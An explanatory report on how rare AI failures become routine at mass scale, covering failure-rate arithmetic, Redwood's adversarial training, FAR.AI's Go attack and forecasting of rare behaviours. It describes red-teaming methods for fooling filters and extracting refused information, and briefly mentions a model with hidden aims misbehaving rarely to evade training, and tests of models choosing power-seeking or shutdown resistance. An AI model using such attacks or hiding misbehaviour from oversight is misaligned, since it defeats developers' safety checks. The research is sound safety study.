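# How mass deployment turns rare AI failures into routine commercial problems

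## What does it mean to say that AI developers ignore rare failures?

A rare failure, or tail failure, is bad behaviour that occurs in a very small share of an AI system's uses. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated the rate of one such failure in a program it had built to continue stories. The program had a filter meant to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt, but about 0.003% of outputs, or one in 33,000, still contained an injury. A tester who read 1,000 outputs would have a 97% chance of finding no injury (0.99997 to the power of 1,000 is 0.970). A public service that ran the same program a million times a day would produce about thirty outputs containing an injury every day.

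A one-in-33,000 mistake harms nobody when it injures a character in a story, but it can hurt someone when large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions or write software. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have worried about rare failures for years. Some of them also suspect that developers, left to commercial incentives, ignore such failures. This report calls that the claim of neglect. The version worth arguing about is that companies spend less on rare failures than the total harm would justify. The literal version, that nobody at an AI company looks at them, is hardly credible. The claim matters to anyone choosing a research topic, since an outsider can do the most good on problems that the companies leave alone.

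### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does over its typical inputs. Write $q(x)$ for the quality of the system's response to an input $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $D$ for the mix of inputs that users ordinarily send. Average-case performance is then the expected value

$$E_{x \sim D}[q(x)].$$

Worst-case performance is the minimum score $q(x)$ that the system could get on any input, including inputs that an attacker chooses. If the system draws its replies at random, the minimum also covers every reply it might give. Worst-case performance can be zero even when average performance is nearly perfect. A failure that occurs once in a million uses and scores zero each time lowers the average by at most 0.000001 but reduces the minimum to zero.

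Go programs show how wide the gap can get. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the attack. The researchers chose Go because they expected it to be a hard target, since Go programs are built to withstand an opponent.

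KataGo lacked robustness, the ability to keep behaving as intended on unusual or hostile inputs. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, describes the aim of robustness research as systems that "endure extreme, unusual, or adversarial events". Better average performance sometimes improves robustness. Image classifiers, for example, resist attacks better after preliminary training on large datasets. But the improvement is not enough. According to FAR.AI's figures from early 2023, the best classifier correctly labelled 91.0% of the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. When an attacker could alter the images imperceptibly, a leading defence could guarantee a correct label for only 54.6%.

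Engineers often count reliability in nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing risks that could permanently curtail humanity's prospects, give the formula: a system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Injuries appeared in about 2.5% of Redwood's original story data and in 0.003% of the filtered output, which is a move from 1.6 nines to 4.5. Each further nine cuts the failures tenfold, but the average hardly notices. Going from four nines to five raises the success rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and a customer who tries a product for an afternoon will not feel it.

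Capability spillover is the use of safety research to make AI systems more capable or quicker to deploy. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who use the term "capabilities externalities", give truthfulness as an example. A developer can make a model more truthful by teaching it more facts, but this also makes it more capable in general. Training the model to be more honest about what it already believes also improves truthfulness, mostly without adding general capability. They recommend that safety researchers measure how a method affects both safety and ordinary performance, and prefer methods that improve only safety.

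### Where the worry comes from

The early versions of the worry had little to do with markets. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in February 2018 that good average performance on the training data is not a sufficient guarantee for powerful systems. His reasoning was roughly this. Training rewards a system for doing well on average over the inputs it meets. The resulting assurance lapses when the inputs change, and even when they stay the same it leaves room for failures of small probability. With a weak system, people can live with that and repair the damage. A powerful one might do something irreversible in a single failure, before anybody has the chance to retrain it. (He was thinking mainly of systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, more than of systems that blunder.)

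He also saw why searching for failures in advance might not be enough. If finding the Nth failure takes $2^N$ seconds, the twentieth takes twelve days and the thirtieth takes thirty-four years. The world is far more complicated than any test, so failures that the search never reached will keep occurring in use. The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a curve, but the same problem arises if search times grow more slowly.

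In a later post, *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano argued that a developer can concentrate on average-case performance if the payoff from any individual action is small. When the inputs shift, the system does badly for a while, but the developer retrains it on the new data and the total loss stays small. A chatbot's bad recipe is low-stakes in this sense, and the developer can handle it well enough by correcting the system after customers complain. In a high-stakes setting, one action can cause a catastrophe before the developer can correct the system.

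Redwood built its story filter to try to make progress on the high-stakes half of the problem. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) observed that most empirical work on aligning powerful AI had aimed at average-case performance. They wanted a system that would avoid even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing its normal job. They assumed that people could recognise a catastrophe if they inspected it, but could not inspect everything. A developer might pay people to read tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but could not do the same for hundreds of millions afterwards.

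The team used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A second model, the filter, scored the new sentence for injury and rejected it if the score was too high. The team first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled snippets. They then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Contractors wrote examples of injuries that the filter missed, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased them to produce more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words most responsible for the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

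Adversarial training made the filter harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, though an attacker with an hour to spend would still get through. On ordinary stories the training made no measurable difference. Of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test set, the filter missed two before the training and two after it. The large drop in the failure rate, from 2.5% to 0.003%, had come earlier, from an ordinary filter with a very strict threshold.

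Redwood also compared the cost of finding failures in the original filter. Sampling outputs at random cost about $10,000, while deliberately attacking the filter with the tool cost about $8. Most of the saving came from searching deliberately rather than from the tool, since contractors without it needed only 20 minutes. A failure that is very rare in ordinary use can therefore still be cheap to cause on purpose.

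Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the team had hoped for many nines of reliability and that the results were "a little bit disappointing compared to what we originally hoped for". Redwood later acknowledged in a note on its announcement that the tone had been too positive for somewhat weak results. Ziegler also described a failure that ordinary testing would probably miss, however much of it was done. A model with hidden aims might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training, and rely on the much greater number of uses in deployment for the misbehavior to occur.

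### The premises of the claim

Christiano's argument and Redwood's experiment are about how hard rare failures are to remove. Neither shows that a company would decline to try. The economic part of the story comes from scattered remarks, and nobody seems to have set out the whole claim of neglect in one place. It is a reconstruction from parts, some of which their authors wrote for other purposes:

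1. Customers pay for average quality.
2. Rare failures cost developers little.
3. Developers therefore invest too little in preventing them.
4. Outside research on rare failures therefore adds much to safety, and little of it spills over into capabilities.

Little written evidence supports the idea that customers pay for average performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika come closest when they remark that "users prefer smarter models", but their point was that training a model on what users like tends to make it more capable. Users could also prefer smarter models while strongly disliking models that occasionally do something awful. Ziegler and colleagues observed that alignment work had concentrated on average performance, but this observation concerns researchers, who have their own reasons. Ziegler told Filan that academics dislike benchmarks on which scores are close to the maximum, because these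 leave little room to distinguish between methods. Benchmarks for the fourth and fifth nines of reliability have this problem, so researchers could neglect rare failures regardless of what customers want.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by FAR.AI in March 2023, said that weaknesses in AI systems were mostly not yet costing anyone "large sums of money". That described the market about three months after ChatGPT opened to the public. The statement also covers only weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, so it doesn't include cases where a chatbot gives a wrong answer to an honest question.

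Several people have said that developers underinvest in safety, or have reason to. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that competition and pressure to produce can push teams to "cut corners on safety" and ignore warnings. They add that a problem is more likely to be neglected when solving it "primarily helps address rare but highly consequential Black Swans", meaning extreme events that hardly anyone expects. Ziegler described a strong incentive for developers to skimp on a safety technique if it makes a system worse at the task they built it for. In Redwood's own experiment, there was almost no such penalty. Human raters judged the filtered sentences about as good as the unfiltered ones, although the filter rejected more than half of the proposals and so required more computing time.

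A more recent complaint, made by Barton-Cooper and Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, is that laboratories are "incentivized to downplay the severity" of the jailbreaks outsiders report to them. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give what its developer has trained it to refuse. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he has seen the process up close, but he also has an interest in better terms for testers. The complaint is only indirect evidence of underinvestment, because a company can play down a flaw in public while its engineers work hard on it.

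Some of the people whose remarks support the claim do not regard adversarial robustness, meaning robustness against deliberate attack, as a neglected field. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022) rates research areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability. It gives adversarial robustness one dot out of three for neglectedness, its lowest mark, and comments that numerous researchers work on it. One paper in the area had more than 10,000 citations. FAR.AI likewise judged in 2023 that the field had received plenty of attention from machine learning researchers but had made modest progress. Hendrycks and Woodside do note two exceptions. Academics seldom study the largest systems, because they lack the computing power, and attacks of a kind that nobody has specified beforehand get little attention. We therefore need to ask who is neglecting what, because a topic can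 be crowded in universities and underfunded inside companies, or the reverse, and citation counts don't show which is the case.

For systems that process images, Hendrycks and Woodside write that "it is quite easy to avoid capabilities externalities", meaning that work on robustness need not improve general capabilities. Nearly all the methods leave ordinary accuracy no better, and adversarial training makes it much worse. One defence that FAR.AI cites cut accuracy on ordinary photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%. A company selling accuracy has good reason not to use such a method, so the loss of accuracy also supports the charge of underinvestment. Hendrycks and Woodside report an exception for text, where adversarial examples written by people seem to improve general capabilities. Chatbots are text systems, so the exception covers much of the present market.

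Even if developers underinvest in a problem, the value of outside work on it depends on what would have happened anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default, and that an extra researcher achieves less on a crowded problem. If a developer was going to fix a failure next quarter, an outsider who fixes it this quarter has gained three months. The claim of neglect therefore depends heavily on developers continuing to lack a motive to fix failures, and FAR.AI did not expect that to last. In a 2023 essay, it predicted that the economic incentive to solve robustness would strengthen as companies deployed profitable but vulnerable systems. It has since become less pessimistic about the technical side as well. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 podcast interview, introduces FAR.AI's Gleave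 as having been "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse. Carlini, speaking as a researcher at Google DeepMind, also described the commercial motive. A University of Edinburgh article quotes him as saying that the field could not deploy machine learning as widely as it would like "if it's trivial to make them do bad things".

The objection from scale goes further, because a service that answers billions of messages a day will have thousands of incidents a day from a one-in-a-million failure, and many of them will affect the developer's own paying customers. If the incidents cost the developer enough, it will pay to remove the failure without prompting. Outside research on the same failure will then add little safety and may help the product ship sooner.

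## How does a one-in-a-million failure come to happen every day?

The thousands of daily incidents come from a single multiplication. Let $N$ be the number of messages that a service answers in a day, and let $p$ be the failure rate, here the probability that any one answer goes wrong in a particular way. Each message adds $p$ to the expected number of failures, so the expected number for the whole day is

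$$E[\text{failures}] = Np.$$

A service that answers a million messages a day, with a failure rate of one in a million, will average one failure a day. This average holds even when one failure makes another more likely, because the expected number of failures is the sum of each message's overall chance of failing.

An average of one does not mean one every day. To find the chance of at least one failure, start from the chance of none. A single answer is fine with probability $1-p$. If answers fail independently of each other, all $N$ of them are fine with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

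$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

If each of $N$ messages fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^N$. This is close to $1-e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small, because $\ln(1-p)$ is then very close to $-p$. With a million messages a day and a failure rate of one in a million, $Np$ is 1 and the chance of at least one failure in a day is $1-e^{-1}$, or about 63%. About 37% of days will have no failure, 37% will have exactly one, and 26% will have two or more. Over three days, the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%.

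Once $Np$ is much above 1, almost every day has at least one failure, so the second formula is no longer useful and only the number of failures per day matters. At $Np = 10$, about one day in 22,000 passes without a failure.

### How many messages there are

ChatGPT passed that point long ago. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 451 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025. These are exact counts, averaged over a week, and several of the researchers work at OpenAI. OpenAI has since given a figure of more than three billion a day, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item from August 2025 that cites CNBC.

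That count is more than a year old. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Bloomberg report, reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 700 million in July 2025. If the average user still sends as many messages as in 2025, ChatGPT now receives roughly 4.4 billion a day. Because this is an extrapolation, the examples below use three billion.

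| Failure rate per message | 1 million messages a day | 451 million a day (ChatGPT, June 2024) | 3 billion a day (ChatGPT, August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 a day | 451 a day | 3,000 a day |
| One in a billion | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 every 2.2 days | 3 a day |
| One in a trillion | 1 every 2,700 years | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 333 days |

At ChatGPT's volume, even the one-in-a-trillion failure has a 67% chance of happening within a year. The middle columns also show how quickly growth can cancel out an improvement in reliability. Between June 2024 and June 2025, a failure with a constant rate of one in a million would have risen from 451 occurrences a day to 2,627. To hold the number at 451, OpenAI would have had to make the failure 5.8 times rarer, an improvement of about three quarters of a nine.

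Google's volumes are at least comparable, but harder to turn into a count of answers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in autumn 2026 that the company handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. That is about 1.7 billion a day, which would mean about 1,700 daily failures at a rate of one in a million, though a visual search need not involve a language model.

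Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, but he did not say how many overviews those users see. If each user saw only one a month, Google would show about 83 million a day. If every search produced one, Google would show nearly 14 billion a day, since TechRound puts its searches at around 5 trillion a year. A one-in-a-million error in the overviews would therefore reach somebody roughly 83 to 14,000 times a day.

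### One in a million of what?

All these rates are per message. A user cares more about the chance that the failure will ever happen to them, and for someone who sends $m$ messages this is

$$1-(1-p)^m \approx mp \quad \text{when } mp \text{ is small.}$$

In July 2025, by Chatterji and colleagues' figures, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. A failure rate of one in a million messages then becomes one in 39,000 users per week. Over a year, in which the average user sends about 1,340 messages, it becomes one in 750, which comes to more than 900,000 people. The number of failures is the same in each case, but "one in a million" and "one in 750" leave very different impressions, so a published rate without its unit and period is close to useless. (OpenAI's figures on mental-health conversations, for instance, include shares of weekly users as well as shares of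 messages.)

The heaviest users also face a higher risk than the average user. Someone who sends 200 messages a day sends 73,000 a year and has a 7% chance of encountering the one-in-a-million failure that year. People also tend to use the product more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Their daily risk therefore rises by half too, even if the model doesn't change.

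The change of unit matters even more for agents, which are programs in which a language model takes a long series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, with little supervision. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step fails with probability $p$, and any failure spoils the whole task. The failure rate per task is then $1-(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 steps and a failure rate of one in a million per step, about 0.1% of tasks fail. At one in 10,000 per step, 9.5% fail, and at one in 1,000, 63% do. To get the thousand-step task back to one failure in a million, the developer would need a rate of one in a billion per step, which is three more nines of reliability than a one-step task needs.

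Assuming that one bad step spoils the task often overstates the failure rate, because an agent can correct some of its mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty line of code may run a test, see the error and fix it. If it catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes this way, the thousand-step task fails once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000. The assumption can also understate the failure rate, because an uncaught mistake may lead to more mistakes. The formula fits best when a single action does damage that later steps cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to the wrong account.

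OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, published in July 2026, reports that agentic work accounts for 99.8% of the tokens the company's models produce each week for internal use. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model handles, each roughly three quarters of an English word.) The figure somewhat exaggerates the shift to agents, since a single agent task can produce as many tokens as hundreds of chats. Still, a failure rate per chat message describes very little of what those models do inside the company.

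Failure rates can also be measured per token. Pichai said Google processes more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. If one failure occurred per trillion tokens, Google would have more than 3,200 failures a month. For answers of 1,000 tokens each, that rate would be one failure per billion answers.

### Failures that cluster

A failure rate is an average over very different messages. Suppose that messages of type $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of the total and fail with probability $p_i$. The overall rate is then

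$$p = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

An overall failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. Every message might carry the same tiny risk, or the model might handle 999,999 of every million messages perfectly and always fail on the other one, such as a question about how two particular medicines interact. Both are possible in a language model, which picks each word at random from a probability distribution. For some questions a terrible answer has a tiny probability, and for others it is nearly certain.

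In both cases, a service with three billion messages a day has 3,000 failures. Someone who hits the first kind can ask again and will almost certainly get a good answer. Someone who asks about the two medicines will get the bad answer every time, as will everyone else who needs to know. A tester who happens to think of that question will find the failure on the first try, while one who does not could run a million other questions without a hint of it. (How a developer might estimate $p$ in such cases is a problem in its own right.)

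Even mild clustering greatly changes the risk for particular people. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Suppose a failure has an overall rate of one in a million messages but occurs only in those conversations, where its rate is therefore one in 19,000. Someone who sends an average number of messages, all about their personal life, then has about a 7% chance of experiencing the failure within a year, compared with 0.13% for the average user. If people who have such conversations are also more likely to be in distress, the failure affects those it can hurt most, and the overall rate doesn't show this.

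The shares $w_i$ also shift over time, so $p$ can rise without any change to the model. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI, and the languages whose share of users has grown fastest since July 2023 are Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. A failure that occurs only in Burmese becomes twice as common overall when the share of Burmese messages doubles. News events can shift the shares within hours, when millions of people ask about the same storm or election. An attacker, like Redwood's contractors, shifts them deliberately by sending only messages likely to make the model fail.

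### One model for everyone

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumed that failures are independent. But all of a chatbot's users share the same few models, and a developer can change those models for everybody at once. ChatGPT has run on a succession of models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and beyond. Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI also occasionally updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its system prompt, written instructions that accompany every query. A badly chosen sentence in the system prompt can therefore affect every conversation on the service.

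Suppose that a company updates its model every day and that one update in 1,000 contains a fault, which ruins 0.1% of all answers until the next day's update removes it. The long-run failure rate is $0.001 \times 0.001$, or one in a million. At three billion messages a day, the expected number of failures is still 3,000 a day, as the first formula predicts. But on 999 days out of 1,000 there are no failures of this kind, and on the remaining day there are three million.

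The second formula is now badly wrong. It puts the probability of a day without failures at $e^{-3000}$, effectively zero, when the true figure is 99.9%. The daily count also varies much more. If failures were independent, it would stay between about 2,890 and 3,110 on 95% of days, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3000}$, or about 55. With the faulty updates, the standard deviation is about 95,000. The company also has a 69% chance of going a whole year without such a failure, so its engineers might understandably conclude that the problem does not exist.

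Whether three million failures in one day are worse than 3,000 a day for 1,000 days depends on the harm. A burst is easy to notice, and the company can end it for everyone by restoring the previous version, whereas a trickle may go on for years. The burst is probably preferable for failures that are low-stakes in Christiano's sense, but when a model gives dangerous advice or an agent deletes files, most of the damage happens before anybody reacts. A developer can limit the damage by releasing each update to 1% of users first, which in this example would cut the failures on the bad day from three million to 30,000.

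Human professionals also make mistakes, and some share the same misconceptions because they read the same textbooks. But they trained at different times and places, and nobody can change the judgement of every doctor in a country overnight.

### Older experience with rare faults

The same arithmetic applied to software in the 1980s. Larry Osterman, then a new recruit working on the operating system DOS 4, was looking into a bug with the system's architect, Gordon Letwin. Osterman suggested an explanation but added that it would take a one-in-a-million chance. As he recalled on his blog at Microsoft (2004), Letwin replied, "In our business, one in a million is next Tuesday". Letwin explained that computers ran so fast that such an event was likely to happen within the next day or so.

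These computers ran at 4.77 megahertz, or 4.77 million clock ticks a second. If the coincidence had a one-in-a-million chance at every tick, it would have happened nearly five times a second. To happen about once a day, it would need around twelve opportunities a second. So Letwin's offhand remark also depends on what counts as one opportunity. Osterman concluded that users will eventually run into essentially every possible race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap in the wrong order.

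Data centres show the same effect with hardware. If 3% of servers fail each year, a single server will run for an average of 33 years before it breaks, and its owner could reasonably ignore the risk. A data centre with 64,000 servers will lose more than five a day. If each server has two disks and 5% of disks fail each year, it will also lose about 17 disks a day. These were ordinary failure rates in 2012, and operators of large data centres treated breakdowns as routine, keeping several copies of everything and designing the software to keep running when a machine failed.

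Bronson (2026), in *Core dump epidemiology*, describes a recent case inside OpenAI, in the database system that lets ChatGPT search past conversations and connected files. More than a dozen times a day, a server program crashed in a way that seemed impossible. The cause turned out to be a flaw in a widely used software library. When the program hit an exception, a signal that interrupts normal processing to deal with a problem, the library had to restore the program's state before it could continue. For about a ten-billionth of a second during that process, a timer signal could overwrite the address of the next instruction. The timer fired roughly every hundredth of a second of processor time, so the chance of a collision was

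$$\frac{10^{-10}}{10^{-2}} = 10^{-8}$$

per exception, or one in 100 million. But an overloaded server produced about 10,000 exceptions a second, which meant a crash every 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours.

The flaw had been in the library for more than 18 years, but OpenAI's servers began to crash only after engineers changed the timer signal handler so that it used more memory. The servers used exceptions and timer signals unusually often, and the crashes became frequent as the load grew. Frequent crashes required the old flaw, the code change and the heavy use.

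Bronson and his colleagues took a long time to work this out, partly because they were looking at two problems at once. Some of the crashes came from a single machine with a faulty processor. When the engineers examined individual crashes in detail, evidence from each problem seemed to rule out the correct explanation of the other. They then wrote a program to sort a year of crash records by type, and the two groups separated immediately. The crashes from that machine were all in one region and had a clear starting date, while the others occurred in many places.

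This failure was in the infrastructure, and the language model itself was behaving normally. But multiplying a small failure rate by a large number of requests produces bad answers just as it produces crashes, and the advice to collect many cases before trying to explain one applies to both. A thousand complaints about false statements may come from one topic the model handles badly and one bad update, and a developer who reads five of them closely might never notice.

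Keeping a second copy, the standard remedy for hardware failures, works much less well for language models. If 5% of disks fail in a year, the chance that a given disk fails today is about one in 7,300. The chance that two given disks both fail today is one in 53 million if they fail independently, so a second copy of the data makes a loss thousands of times less likely. But if a language model always gets a question wrong, a second copy of the model will get it wrong too. Asking twice helps only when the failure comes from the random choice of words and there is a way to tell which answer is good.

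A separate filter that checks the model's answers can lower the failure rate, but how much depends on whether the filter and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose the filter misses 1% of bad answers overall. If its misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, it reduces a failure rate of one in a million to one in 100 million. But if the unusual wording that makes the model fail also makes the filter miss half of those failures, the rate falls only to one in two million.

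Repairs also differ. Technicians can replace a broken disk, and Bronson's team ended the library crashes by switching libraries. A false answer about two medicines usually doesn't come from a single faulty line of code. The developer has to retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter, and any of these can affect answers to other questions.

Crashes are also easier to detect than wrong answers. When a server program crashes, it stops responding, and OpenAI's system automatically saves a snapshot of the program's memory for engineers to study. A chatbot states a wrong dose in the same confident prose as the right one, and the server records both replies as successful.

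## Can a developer measure a failure rate too small to show up in testing?

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run the model many times and count the failures. If the rate is small enough there will be none to count, and the developer learns only that it lies below some limit. Suppose that $n$ test queries produce no failure. With a failure rate of $p$ per query, a clean run like this has a probability of $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

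$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model answers a thousand test queries without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. At ChatGPT's volume, that could still mean up to nine million failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million queries without a failure.

A higher level of confidence costs more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested language models on school mathematics problems, and on some of these a model made no mistake in a million runs. The 99% confidence interval for its failure rate still ran from zero to 5.3 in a million. (The factor is 5.3 instead of 3 because a two-sided 99% interval leaves 0.5% above its upper end, and $-\ln 0.005$ is 5.3.)

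Estimating the failure rate itself takes even more runs than setting an upper limit on it. The standard error of a measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ is the number of runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take ten million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. For the same relative error, a rate of one in a million would take 100 million runs.

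ChatGPT answers three million messages in about a minute and a half, so a large developer could produce that many test answers. But a person or an automated grader has to judge each one. The bound also holds only if the test queries are a random sample of what users will send. Deliberate attacks, like those of Redwood's contractors, find failures with far less testing, but they don't show how often an ordinary user will run into one.

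### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test records the same pass whether the model had a one-in-100 chance of answering a query badly or a one-in-ten-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the queries a model passed despite a relatively high chance of answering badly to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

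They start from the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one fixed query $x$, sampled again, produces a given behaviour:

$$p(x) = P(\text{an output sampled for } x \text{ shows the behaviour}).$$

A developer can measure how often a model fails on a query by sending the query hundreds of times and counting the failures. If the failure is a particular sentence, the developer can instead calculate its exact probability, however small, from a single pass through the model. The model assigns a probability to each next word, and multiplying these along the sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

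The developer next has to estimate how risky the worst query becomes as the number of queries grows. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, so a deployment of $n$ queries will contain about one query at least that risky. A test with 1,000 queries gives an estimate of $Q_p(100)$ and a rough estimate of $Q_p(1000)$, but the developer wants to know $Q_p(n)$ for $n$ of 100,000 or more.

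To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. The point of this odd-looking transformation is that it should make the tail of the distribution simple. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, says that for a wide class of distributions the share of values above a high threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for large $\psi$

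$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

a straight line with a negative slope $a$. Jones and colleagues fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and ignore the rest.

The forecast comes from extending the line. Write $Q_\psi(n)$ for the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(Q_\psi(n)) = 1/n$. Then

$$-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

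(The paper prints $\log n - b$ in its last line, which appears to be a slip, since it does not follow from the line before.) Undoing the transformation gives

$$Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

For brevity, this invented example fits the line to two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 100,000. The line through these points has $a \approx -12.6$ and $b \approx -37.8$ and gives the following forecast.

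| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 |

With the printed sign, the formula would give the riskiest of 1,000 queries a failure probability of 97% instead of one in 100,000, so anyone who copies it will notice the error quickly.

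The developer can use the same line for two other forecasts. To estimate what share of queries will fail at least, say, 1% of the time, the developer solves $Q_p(n) = 0.01$ for $n$, and the share is $1/n$. To estimate the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment goes wrong, the developer uses the previous section's formula for this chance, with a separate probability for each query. The chance can be high even if the riskiest query is fairly safe, because many small probabilities add up.

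For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of harmful information that a model should withhold. For each one, they had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries designed to extract it. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying both. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the test (a log-normal model of the underlying probabilities), so the bulk of the queries determined the estimated tail.

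The method's forecasts are usually about right but occasionally very wrong. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the truth. That margin is generous, since a forecast of one in 10,000 counts as a success if the truth is anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts across all the sizes tested came within the same margin. The average error there was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), against 250 (2.4) for the log-normal baseline. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

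The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate leads a developer to think a model is safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. The two methods differed much more in estimating the share of queries above a threshold, where the straight-line method was off by a factor of six or seven and the baseline by a factor of thousands.

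Two smaller experiments came closer to real use. In one, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seizing power or resisting shutdown. The team's forecasts of how many such instructions would lead to a bad choice were off by a factor of about 11, compared with a factor of more than 10,000 for the baseline. In the other, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of one sentence. The team correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time in 75% of cases.

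Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. They also assume that users will send the same kind of queries as the testers, which an attacker who adapts to the model will not do. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and going from 1,000 queries to three billion is six and a half. They regard the longer forecast as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which is reasonable if the line stays straight. In the invented example, a moderate error in the slope shifts the forecast for 100,000 queries by a factor of about seven and the forecast for three billion by about twenty.

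The assumption that the line stays straight could be badly wrong. In the earlier example, only one message in a million contains the question about two medicines that the model always gets wrong. A test with 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing that question. The ten highest scores would then come from other questions and give no indication that it exists.

A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), trains an agent to make its tail risk easier to forecast. It applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues during training, dividing the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large one that stands in for deployment. Making the risk easier to forecast does not necessarily make it smaller.

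### Sampling from a worse model

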